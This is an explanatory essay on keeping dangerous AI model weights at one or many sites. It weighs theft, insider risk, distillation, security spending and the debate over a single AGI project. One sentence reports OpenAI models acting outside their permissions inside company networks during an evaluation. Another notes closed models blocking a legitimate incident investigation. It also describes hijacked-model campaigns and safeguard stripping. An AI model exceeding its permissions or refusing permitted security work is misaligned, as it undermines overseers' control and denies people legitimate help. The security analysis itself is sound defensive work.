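# Holding dangerous AI capabilities in a few secure sites or in many: number of leak vectors, size of a compromise, and security measures

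## What is being protected, and from whom

Some AI models have capabilities that their developers do not want everyone to have, such as breaking into computer networks or giving real help with a biological weapon. Anyone who holds such a model must decide how many places to keep it in. A company could keep it in one heavily guarded facility, run it in a handful of data centres, or distribute it to thousands of organisations to run on their own machines. Fewer places usually mean fewer ways for the model to get out. But a failure at one of a few sites may do more damage, and a single site that holds everything may attract attackers who would have ignored a smaller one. People who manage nuclear material, smallpox virus and large computer systems have faced similar choices for decades, and much of the usable evidence comes from them.

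### Weights and copies

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the program and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The trained model's abilities are stored in these weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished weights take up terabytes, and one large hard drive holds several.

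A copy of that file does everything the original does. According to RAND, a thief who has it needs only two more things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, adds that a competitor with stolen weights can run or adapt the model at negligible marginal cost.

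The owner still has the original after such a theft but cannot get the copy back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for models that developers publish on purpose. A hosting platform can delete a published model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can upload it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies.

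A thief can also undo much of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes an adversary stripping the safeguards from a stolen model and redistributing the unconstrained version at scale.

### Holding a model and using it

Most people who use a powerful model never hold its weights. They have use access, which means they send requests to a machine that the operator controls. The operator can read the requests, refuse some of them, and withdraw access by closing accounts. Through this oversight, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes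 the discovery partly to Claude running on a system that the company oversees.

That kind of oversight is much harder with an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Some attackers choose such models for this reason. Techzine reported in September 2026 that a group Google's threat analysts link to China runs open-weight models on hacked machines so that no commercial provider can monitor it.

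Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. A model at the closed end, such as Google's Flamingo, cannot be queried by outsiders at all. Next come models that people reach through one application, models that other software can call through a programming interface (an API), and models that customers may also fine-tune (train a little further for their own purposes) while the developer keeps the weights. After that come models that users download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The step from fine-tuning to downloading is the one that matters for the question of sites, because the operator cannot withdraw access to a model once users have downloaded it.

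### Three things that can leak

The weights are the most obvious target. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Presumably those count as leaks rather than thefts. In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks, which hosts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's notice, lists the unfinished model weights of a few customers among the data the criminals reached. According to Techzine, Google's analysts also report thefts of proprietary models from organisations in sectors such as healthcare, pharmaceuticals and government. These later reports make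 it hard to claim that weights are never stolen, but none of the incidents is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's best model.

Technical knowledge covers the architecture, the training methods and the many small tricks that make a model good. A thief who has only this knowledge must still find the data and computing power to train a model, so the harm arrives later, but the knowledge also helps with every later model. It is also harder to guard than the weights. RAND points out that an engineer can memorise an architecture, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, similarly notes that algorithmic secrets can be a couple of lines of code, and adds that they also help an enemy who wants to sabotage the company. Moving all the weights into one building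 does little to protect this knowledge unless the researchers move in too, and Thiergart doubts that they would.

The third loss is unauthorised use, in which somebody queries the model without permission but does not take the weights. Criminals now do this on a large scale, a practice called "LLMjacking". Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests, many of them attempts with stolen API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model). One group sent its full working instructions, which told the model to scan for targets, break in and steal credentials for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October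 breaches*, reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day and totals of $1 million for some victims. Restricted models are also at risk. In April 2026 there was unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had given only a limited release.

Unauthorized use of a model is in principle easier to stop than use of stolen weights, because the operator can revoke the access key, though this doesn't undo what the intruder has already done. Someone with access can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The new model imitates the original without containing its weights, and its owner keeps it after losing access. A site can therefore lose part of a capability through ordinary use of the model, even if its weights are perfectly guarded. eSecurity Planet's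 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six AI firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to Techzine, some campaigns against Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts.

### Sites, access points and routes out

A site is one place, under one security system, that holds the full weights or a usable part of them. An enclave is a facility or isolated network built to hold a dangerous capability under strict access control. Every enclave that holds weights is a site, but many sites are not enclaves. Thiergart mentions that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops in 2025. Each such laptop is a poorly guarded site, so a developer may well have more sites than it thinks. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes extra, less secure copies for this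 reason.

The word "enclave" is ambiguous because processor engineers also use it for a protected area inside a chip that hides data and code from the rest of the machine. A less confusing name for this feature is "trusted execution environment". Whether a site has the feature doesn't depend on how well it is guarded, so an ordinary rented data centre may contain thousands of these environments and a heavily guarded building may contain none.

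An access point is any person, account, machine or interface through which someone can reach the capability. A leak vector is a route by which weights, technical knowledge or unauthorised use can get out. One access point may open several leak vectors. For example, an engineer's account might let an intruder copy the weights, read the training code and query the model. At Fireworks the attackers used internal credentials early in October, and later that month they came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The second route depended on the provider's security, and a firm that counts only its own access points can easily miss such a route. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, including unpatched software, bribes, vendors with access and armed break-ins.

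Incident consequence is the harm that follows from one successful compromise. If ten sites hold the same model, stealing a complete copy of its weights does nearly the same harm whether the thief takes it from the least secure site or the most secure.

### Four arrangements

In a single-site arrangement, a government laboratory might keep a model for designing cyberattacks on one isolated network and allow no other copy. A fire could destroy the model, but a backup in another building would be a second site.

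A company that sells a closed model over the internet usually has a few sites that each hold a full copy. Training can stay on a purpose-built cluster under fairly tight control, but according to *CloakLM*, serving customers spreads the model across rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions, where the same weights remain unchanged through millions of requests.

Open-weight models are the clearest case of full copies held at many sites. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can run anywhere with enough hardware, and nobody has a full list of those places. Security is one reason people accept this. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in after closed models' safeguards blocked the work as a suspected attack. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter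 that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

An operator can also keep different capabilities, or parts of a single model, at separate sites. One laboratory might keep a model that is good at biology and another a model that is good at hacking, so that a thief at either gets only one. Or the operator might split a single model, with half its layers in one building and half in another. This is possible because large models already run across many chips that pass intermediate results to each other, but distance slows the model down and an outage in either building stops it. A thief then has to succeed twice, but only if the buildings fail independently. If one administrator can log in to both, a single stolen password opens both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw, supplier or insider defeats several sites or safeguards at once.

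The number of access points is a separate choice in all four arrangements. A single site may serve thousands of users over a network, and each account is an access point. Three sites with twenty vetted users between them could have far fewer. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not need free read access to its full weights, so an operator can offer an interface that returns answers and resists copying. Closing nine out of ten data centres while keeping every customer account would reduce the number of places from which someone can steal the weights, but the risk from stolen keys would stay about the same.

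### The attackers

Criminals mostly want money. Fireworks described the group behind its first breach as well known and financially motivated. Techzine reports that stolen access to models sells on underground markets for 40 to 60 percent below the retail price. Such criminals look for easy targets, and moderately good security sends many of them elsewhere.

An insider is a person with authorised access who steals, leaks or helps an attacker. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on many points, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An outsider can also recruit an insider by bribing or extorting someone with access, or place one by getting an accomplice hired.

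States are harder to assess. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states, and matches a security level to each. Of its 38 attack vectors, eight are feasible for one or both of the top two classes but probably not for the lower three. RAND's experts disagreed more about the upper classes than about the lower ones. Many of those with a national security background said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on known cases will tend to be too low. A state has usually paid for its tools already, so attacking one more target costs it little. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that security assessments found that both companies' defenses fell short of what they would need against government-backed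 hackers.

The model itself can also act outside its permissions. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI had to investigate what its models had done inside its own network and Hugging Face's during an evaluation (OpenAI, 2026).

No site can defeat every attacker, so its operator has to decide which ones it must defeat. Nuclear regulators record this decision as a design basis threat, which describes the attackers' numbers and capabilities. For AI, the decision depends on how many sites there are, because that affects the value of what each site holds, and so who attacks it. Expected harm is roughly the sum, over every kind of compromise, of its probability multiplied by its incident consequence. Removing a site eliminates some chances of compromise, but it may also raise the consequence of a failure at the remaining sites, or draw state attackers to sites that only criminals used to target.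 When does removing sites lower expected harm, and what must the remaining sites then be able to do?

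## Models of how the number of sites changes the risk

### Full copies at several sites

Suppose that each of n sites holds a full copy of a model, and that each has the same chance, p, of losing it to a thief in a given year. Suppose also that the sites are independent, so a theft at one makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. One site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. The chances of independent events multiply, so all n sites get through it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

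1 − (1 − p)^n

When each site holds a full copy, the chance of at least one theft is nearly the only figure that matters, because a second stolen copy adds little to the harm of the first. A single site with a yearly theft risk of q is safer than n sites that each have an independent yearly risk of p, as long as q is below 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In an example with invented numbers, ten sites hold the same model, each has a 2% chance a year of having it stolen, and a theft does 100 units of harm. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, so the expected loss is 18.3 units a year. A single site with the same 2% risk has an expected loss of 2 units a year. Even if its risk were nine times as high, its expected loss would be 18 units, still slightly less than that of the ten sites.

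The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of sites and levels of risk. Each entry is the chance of at least one theft in a year, so q must stay below it.

| Yearly risk at each site | 2 sites | 5 sites | 10 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

A single site can be several times as risky as each of ten sites before it carries more risk than all ten together. The limit is almost ten times if security is very good and 6.5 times if it is poor. An operator can therefore compare the two arrangements without knowing whether p is 0.2% or 2%, provided it has some idea of the ratio of q to p. Risk accumulates over years as it does over sites, so one site that keeps a model for ten years at 2% a year has the same 18.3% risk as ten sites that each keep it for one year.

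### A part at each site

The ten sites could instead each hold a tenth of what there is to steal, such as one of ten dangerous capabilities, each in its own model. If the theft of each tenth does 10 units of harm, the expected loss is ten sites times 2% times 10 units, or 2 units a year, the same as for one site that holds everything at 2%. But the single site has a 2% chance of losing all 100 units in one year, while the ten sites have an 18.3% chance of losing at least one part, a 1.6% chance of losing two or more, and about a 1 in 10^17 chance of losing all ten. Someone who can tolerate small losses but not a catastrophe should therefore prefer the ten sites.

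That equality holds only if harm is proportional to the share stolen, which it often won't be for dangerous capabilities. For example, the ten models might overlap so much that a thief with any one of them can do 80 units of harm, and the other nine together add only 20. The single site then still has an expected loss of 2 units, while the ten sites have about 14.7, not far below the figure for ten full copies. The two arrangements have equal expected losses when the first stolen part does exactly a tenth of the total harm, and the ten sites have the higher loss when it does more.

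Dividing a model between two buildings can also reduce harm, because a thief with only one half may be unable to run it. If each building has a 2% chance of a theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both halves that year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is one-fiftieth of the risk for a single site.

### Flaws that several sites share

Real sites are rarely independent, since they often share software, suppliers or administrators. Suppose there is a 1% chance a year of a flaw that lets a thief into all ten sites at once, on top of each site's own 2% chance of theft. If each site holds a full copy, the chance of at least one theft rises only slightly, from 18.3% to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98^10, or 19.1%. If the model is split into parts across the ten sites, the chance of losing all ten parts rises from almost zero to about 1%, which removes most of the reason for splitting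 it. For a model divided between two buildings, the risk rises from 0.04% to 1.04%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw.

A shared flaw can also lower the chance of a theft, if it accounts for half of each site's 2% risk rather than adding to it. Thefts then tend to fall in the same years, and the chance of at least one drops to 10.6%. If the ten sites were always compromised together or not at all, ten full copies would be no riskier than one. Common-cause failures are therefore bad for an operator who relies on some sites surviving, but an operator who loses everything at the first theft is better off when failures coincide, as long as the total risk at each site stays the same.

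This distinction is easy to miss in the best-known argument about common failures in computing. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because nearly all personal computers shared the same vulnerabilities. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer could spread easily because the machines were so alike. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but that only using different kinds of machine protects against this kind of cascade, because the spares have the same vulnerabilities. The report's publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft.

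In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the argument against monocultures, which he had helped to write. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, and the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, so one system secured by experts can be much safer than two set up by less skilled staff. Third, two or three varieties give little protection, while each additional variety gives attackers another place to look for vulnerabilities. Bradner (2004) estimated that if an organisation used ten vendors who shared no code, any one flaw would put about 10% of its machines at risk, but he thought it next to impossible to find more than three such vendors. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith pointed out that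 an airline standardises its aircraft to save money, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet.

These authors mostly wanted to keep computers working. If a worm disables half of a company's machines, the other half can carry on. But when ten sites each hold a full copy of the weights, a thief needs to break into only one. Schneier's point about attackers having more places to look therefore applies especially to full copies, because ten different security systems mean ten chances that one of them has a hole. Diversity makes sense where the thief must defeat several sites or barriers to get anything useful.

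Whether uniform systems are safer also depends on the kind of attack. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), by Fred Schneider and Ken Birman, reports on a workshop for the US Air Force, which was planning to put the same software on all its desktop computers. The report separates three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine was set up. Uniform systems are a good defence against these, because experts can get one configuration right and copy it. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and uniformity makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit one machine's assumptions about another, and diverse machines raise the risk that one compromised machine will bring down the whole network.

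One proposed compromise is to run the same software everywhere but have each machine randomly rearrange how it is laid out in memory, so that an attack built for one machine usually fails on the next. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination "a very sensible defense". The rearrangement does not always work, and it tends to turn a break-in into a crash. The Air Force had reason to dislike that because it needs its computers in combat, but an operator guarding model weights would usually prefer a crash to a theft.

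### Attackers who choose their target

Attackers choose their targets, which a fixed yearly risk of 2% per site does not account for. The 2% could consist of a 10% chance that a capable attacker tries and a 20% chance that the attempt works. Suppose the single site attracts a state attacker, raising the chance of a serious attempt to 60% and the chance of success to 40%. Then the single site's yearly risk, q, is 24%, and ten sites are safer because the chance of at least one theft among them is 18.3%. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the possibility that a merged AI project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

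Whether moving to one site attracts more attacks should depend on what the move brings together. If ten sites held full copies, closing nine of them does not give an attacker more to steal at the tenth. A state that wants the model already had a reason to attack, and it could choose the worst-guarded of the ten. Consolidation is more worrying when it gathers things that were held separately, such as the models of several companies, or the weights and the researchers who know how to build the next version. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, describes a similar effect in ordinary software. Popular products attract more attacks partly because each additional user makes a working attack more valuable.

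Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives a simple model of when an attacker gives up. Each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d. The defender gains v if the system holds, and the attacker gains w if it fails. The chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If c/v is smaller than d/w, meaning that defence costs less relative to its payoff than attack does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep it at that maximum.

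Putting more valuable things in one place raises both v and w. If both double, the comparison does not change, so a bigger prize alone need not favour the attacker. It does if the defender bears only part of the loss. A company may count its lost revenue and ignore most of the harm to the public, while a foreign state counts the full military value of the model. In that case, a government could deter an attack that a company could not.

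### Splitting the security budget

So far every site has had the same security whether there was one or ten. In practice ten sites at the level of one cost roughly ten times as much. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offer a formula for what happens when each gets less. They write the chance that an attack succeeds as

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where v is the chance of success without extra protection, z is the money spent on it, and α and β describe how much protection the money buys. Each additional dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before.

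In the invented example, suppose a site without extra protection has a 22% chance a year of losing its weights, β is 1, and α is 1 for each million dollars. Spending $10 million on one site divides the 22% by 11, which gives the earlier 2%. If the operator spreads the same $10 million over ten sites, each gets $1 million and has a risk of 11%. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.89^10, or 68.8%. If every site holds a full copy, the single site's advantage grows from a factor of 9 to a factor of 34. Bunn and Harrell (2012) similarly argue in *Consolidation* that states can secure nuclear material better and for less money when they have fewer places to protect.

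The same formula gives the best amount to spend on protection, which is the point where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If a theft from the single site costs the operator $550 million, the expected loss without protection is 22% of that, or $121 million, and the best amount to spend is $10 million, about 8% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss for this family of formulas and one other.

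In that second family, S = v^(αz + 1), information that is already very exposed becomes extremely expensive to protect. With the paper's parameters and a potential loss of $400,000, it is best to spend nothing when the chance of a breach is below about 10%, because the information is safe enough, or above about 70%, because the money would hardly help. The paper's example of very exposed information is a planned sale of a business unit, which so many people know about that it is nearly public. Some technical knowledge about AI may be similarly exposed. If a site that holds weights is very leaky, the sensible alternative to spending nothing on security is to close it.

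The well-known 37% rule of thumb is a poor guide for dangerous AI models. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a formula that meets all the original conditions and calls for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. If one condition is relaxed slightly, the share can come close to 100%. He also saw no reason to think that either of the original families of formulas describes a real case. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and did not model one investment that protects several things with correlated risks, and both omissions matter here. They also assumed that protection has no fixed costs, but a guarded building has many, which is another reason to have few such buildings. They held the threat constant, whereas *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lets attacks come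 in bursts.

A bigger problem is that the operator may count only its own loss. Suppose a theft costs the operator $550 million but costs everyone combined $55 billion. For the full loss, the same formula gives $109 million as the right amount to spend, and the yearly risk falls from 2% to 0.2%. A company that counts only its own loss would spend less than a tenth of that. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes an extension of the model that includes harm to others, in which the best amount to spend rises by at most 37% of the expected outside loss.

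### Many operators and the weakest site

Assuming equal risk at every site is also a simplification. Suppose nine of the ten sites are well secured, each with a 0.5% chance of theft a year, and the tenth is poorly secured, with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 14.0%. Halving the risk at all nine well-secured sites lowers it to 12.0%, while halving the risk at the poorly secured site alone lowers it to 9.2%.

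Varian mainly studies how much effort people make when safety depends on several of them. He compares three cases, using a city wall as the example. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest link case, attackers come over the lowest point. In the best shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

Keeping full copies at many sites is close to the weakest-link case. Safety then depends on the operator with the least to gain from security relative to its cost, because no other operator has a reason to do much better. When operators differ in their costs, adding more makes the system less reliable, since the worst of fifty is likely to be worse than the worst of five. When they are identical, Varian finds that their number doesn't affect how much effort each one makes, but under the independent-theft formula, more sites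 still give a thief more chances.

The total-effort case would fit operators who find and fix security holes in software they all use, since each fix helps everyone. Adding participants makes this system more reliable, but each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In Varian's simplest version, the operator with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and the others free-ride.

Dividing a model between two buildings resembles the best-shot case, because a thief needs both parts and one well-secured building is enough to stop the theft. Each team may again be tempted to rely on the other's security. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that this can make a system with more backups less reliable, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has made a related argument about guards at nuclear facilities.

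Varian also finds that, in the total-effort case, a fine on the operator who can prevent failure most cheaply gives the right result. In the weakest-link case, making operators pay for any failure, however careful they were, is generally not enough. A court or regulator has to set a level of care for each operator and hold those who fall short liable. So whoever allows many sites to hold the same dangerous model needs a minimum standard for all of them, and has to be able to check that even the least secure site meets it.

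### Insiders

The same calculation applies to people. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance a year of stealing them or helping a thief. With 100 people, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. With 1,000 people, it is 63.2%. In this calculation, the risk is the same whether the 1,000 people work in one building or in ten.

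Adding insiders to the example can reverse its result. If each of the ten sites has ten trusted people, 100 in all, and a 2% risk from outsiders, the chance of at least one theft is 26.1%. A single site with the same 100 people and the same 2% risk from outsiders has a risk of 11.3%. But if the single site is a big laboratory that gives 1,000 people access, its risk is 64.0%. It becomes riskier than the ten small sites combined at about 280 people. Forethought notes more generally that some attack surface grows with the number of projects and some with their total size, including the number of people and buildings.

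An operator who moves to one site but keeps everyone's access therefore reduces only the risk from buildings and networks. The 0.1% figure also depends on each person being able to take the weights alone. If a theft needs two people to cooperate, or if most staff can only query the model, headcount matters much less.

### What a thief can do with the weights

The loss has so far been fixed at 100 units, but stolen weights do nothing until the thief runs them on suitable machines. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this could make them much less valuable. Developers can improve a model's answers by training it with more computing power, or by letting it compute for longer on each question, which is called scaling inference. The developer pays for training once and a thief benefits from it for free, but whoever runs the model has to pay for inference every time.

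Ord considers a scenario in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 and the computing power per answer grows a hundredfold. Stealing the model would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says was falling by about a factor of four each year. A thief who wanted to use the model as widely as leading models are used today would still have to pay most of the total cost.

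His rough formula for the computing power that a model uses over its lifetime, leaving aside the later stages of training, is

C ≈ ND + dNI

where N is the number of parameters (the weights), D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens per answer. For a GPT-4-level model he takes N as 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 10^3. Training then costs 10^25 units and each answer 10^15, so ten billion answers use as much computing power as the training did. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, 100 million answers are enough.

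The need for computing power limits some kinds of harm much more than others. At RAND's price of up to half a cent per thousand tokens, ten billion of these longer answers would cost a thief as much as $5 billion, while a thousand would cost at most $500. So it would restrain someone who wants to run a rival service or attack a huge number of networks at once, but hardly someone who wants help with one biological weapon. Ord makes the same point in his appendix, noting that a single question could take trillions of tokens before it noticeably affected the total. The restraint is also weak for a state with its own data centres, and for criminals who run models on hacked machines.

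Where computing power limits the harm, a second theft adds to it appreciably, because a second thief brings more machines. For ten full copies, counting the expected number of thefts rather than only the chance of at least one raises the effective risk from 18.3% to 20%, which barely changes the comparison with a single site.

Ord also describes a different future, in which developers use the extra computing power during training. They let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it didn't. If language models develop like this, more of their ability will be in the weights and a thief will need less computing power to use it, so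 stolen weights could become more valuable again.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

The formulas require a yearly risk per site, and nobody has that figure for AI. The lack of a confirmed theft from a leading developer is weak evidence of low risk, because the record is short. Thirty site-years without a theft (ten sites for three years, for example) would still be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 9.5% per site, at 95% confidence. Ruling out risks above 2% would take about 150 site-years without a theft, assuming that operators notice every theft.

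Gordon and Loeb admitted that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of an attack or of its success, even for ordinary business data. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk of losing a model's weights, so the α and β in the example are guesses. So is the share of the risk that comes from flaws common to several sites. Schneider's workshop report found no principled way to weigh uniform systems against diverse ones, and said that researchers without security clearances didn't know how common each kind of attack was.

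The rate at which trusted staff steal weights is unknown, as is the fraction of the total harm that a thief could do with part of a model or with one capability out of several. If each site holds a full copy, the single site is safer by a factor of about nine in the basic example, so it would probably remain safer even if estimates of these two quantities were far off. The result also depends on how attackers respond. The single site would still be safer if closing the other nine made a state try twice as hard to breach it, but not if the state tried twenty times as hard. No one has measured this response for AI.

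## The argument over one AI project or several

The largest consolidation under discussion would merge the leading Western AI developers into one project or close all but one of them. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

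Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea for Forethought in December 2024 and updated their analysis in March 2025. They call it a rough research note. Much of it is about whether companies and countries would race each other, but it also covers theft and misuse.

The number of AI projects does not determine the number of sites. One project might run its model in a dozen data centres, and three companies could keep theirs in one guarded building. Merging three companies gives thieves fewer places to try only if the merged project closes some of their sites.

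### How a merger would change the chance of theft

Forethought expects one project to have more money for security than any one of several projects would, and probably access to the government's own protection. It would also have fewer security systems that could fail. But it might be very large. In Hadshar's example, the government replaces three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000 people. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights, as the insider example assumed, the chance of at least one such theft in a year rises from 25.9% to 63.2%.

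One commenter objected that Hadshar's example compares a small industry with a much bigger project. The commenter argued that, with the same total staff and money, a single project has less to defend because engineers need to check one set of software libraries instead of three. That seems right for a merger that adds no staff or money. But Hadshar's example depends on a forecast that the government would merge the projects to beat China and then greatly increase staff and funding. It also assumes that all 1,000 employees can access the weights.

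Another commenter questioned Forethought's worry about earlier and more serious attacks, and thought the arrangements should be compared when their models are equally capable, not on the same date. A project with everyone's chips might have a better model in any given year, which would account for some of the extra motive to steal. Hadshar thought some extra motive would remain even at equal capability, because Chinese leaders would take the merger as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive. She conceded that an early thief would get a weaker model, but doubted that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous.

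The attackers' response matters more here than in the example of ten sites, because the realistic alternative to one project is perhaps two to five projects. If each project has a 2% yearly risk, merging two of them no longer reduces the total risk once the merger roughly doubles the risk at the remaining project. For a merger of five, the risk at the remaining project would have to rise nearly fivefold.

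Forethought concludes that the effect on theft by China is unclear, but that a merger would be more likely to stop weaker thieves. For example, suppose better security cuts a state's chance of success per attempt from 20% to 10%, but the state tries twice a year instead of once. Its yearly chance of getting the weights falls only from 20% to 19%. The same security might completely shut out a criminal group with no new reason to try. One commenter replied that better security makes theft more expensive for China too, which should discourage it. Hadshar agreed, but expected China to be less discouraged than others because it is more competent and wants the weights more.

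No merger has happened yet, so we haven't been able to observe how China would respond to one. The claim about weaker thieves is easier to accept because it depends only on better security, not on a guess about motives. But a state that steals the weights becomes another site with a full copy, and criminals could then steal them from there.

### Securing several projects

Some commenters rejected Forethought's view that the government could secure several projects well enough. One argued that the projects together would be only as secure as the least secure of them, and that more projects would mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. Hadshar answered that each project only has to be secure enough for the risk it poses, even if a single project would be more secure. She expected the US government to be able to bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe SL5, the top two levels on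 RAND's security scale.

The two positions are arithmetically compatible. Five projects with a 0.2% yearly risk each are together safer than a single project at 2%, but one poorly secured project among the five would reverse that. Hadshar and the commenter disagree about whether a government could make every project meet a high standard.

There is little evidence that it could do so soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that security varies across the industry and may not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. RAND found that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help. This supports government involvement, but governments can help several companies as well as one. Forethought suggests that officials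 could set very high standards and leave companies to meet them, since the profits from AI would give companies a strong reason to comply. It adds that this is not an expert security judgment and could be wrong.

Competition may also weaken security, because a company afraid of falling behind has a reason to put off expensive protection. A single project would remove that pressure between Western companies, though perhaps not between its own teams. Forethought thinks regulation could have much of the same effect, but admits that such a young field is hard to regulate well. It also thinks rivals have an incentive to examine each other's systems and expose failings.

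### Keeping models where inspectors can watch them

A government might want model weights kept in a few known places even if nobody were trying to steal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. To monitor how a country uses a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy. One promising method, they suggest, is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

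Inspectors could begin by visiting declared data centres, counting the AI chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Servers around the world might confirm where newer chips are by timing their replies, although a country that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result. The operator would keep a record of the chips' work, and inspectors would check it by rerunning part of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few to hide a violation.

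For inspectors, a complete list of sites matters more than a short one. With enough staff they can watch ten declared data centres, but they would miss a stolen copy running in an undeclared eleventh. Concentrating chips still makes inspection easier, according to Scher and Thiergart, because fewer governments have to cooperate. This is a good reason to keep dangerous models in few countries and not to publish their weights. It isn't a reason to have only one project, and an agreement between the United States and China implies at least two.

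The method assumes, among other things, that dangerous models need large, visible data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to train a model across many smaller ones, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small facilities. The method also assumes that its tools will work against a state that is trying to cheat. Most of these tools need years of research first, and existing chips may not resist such an attacker, although physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology.

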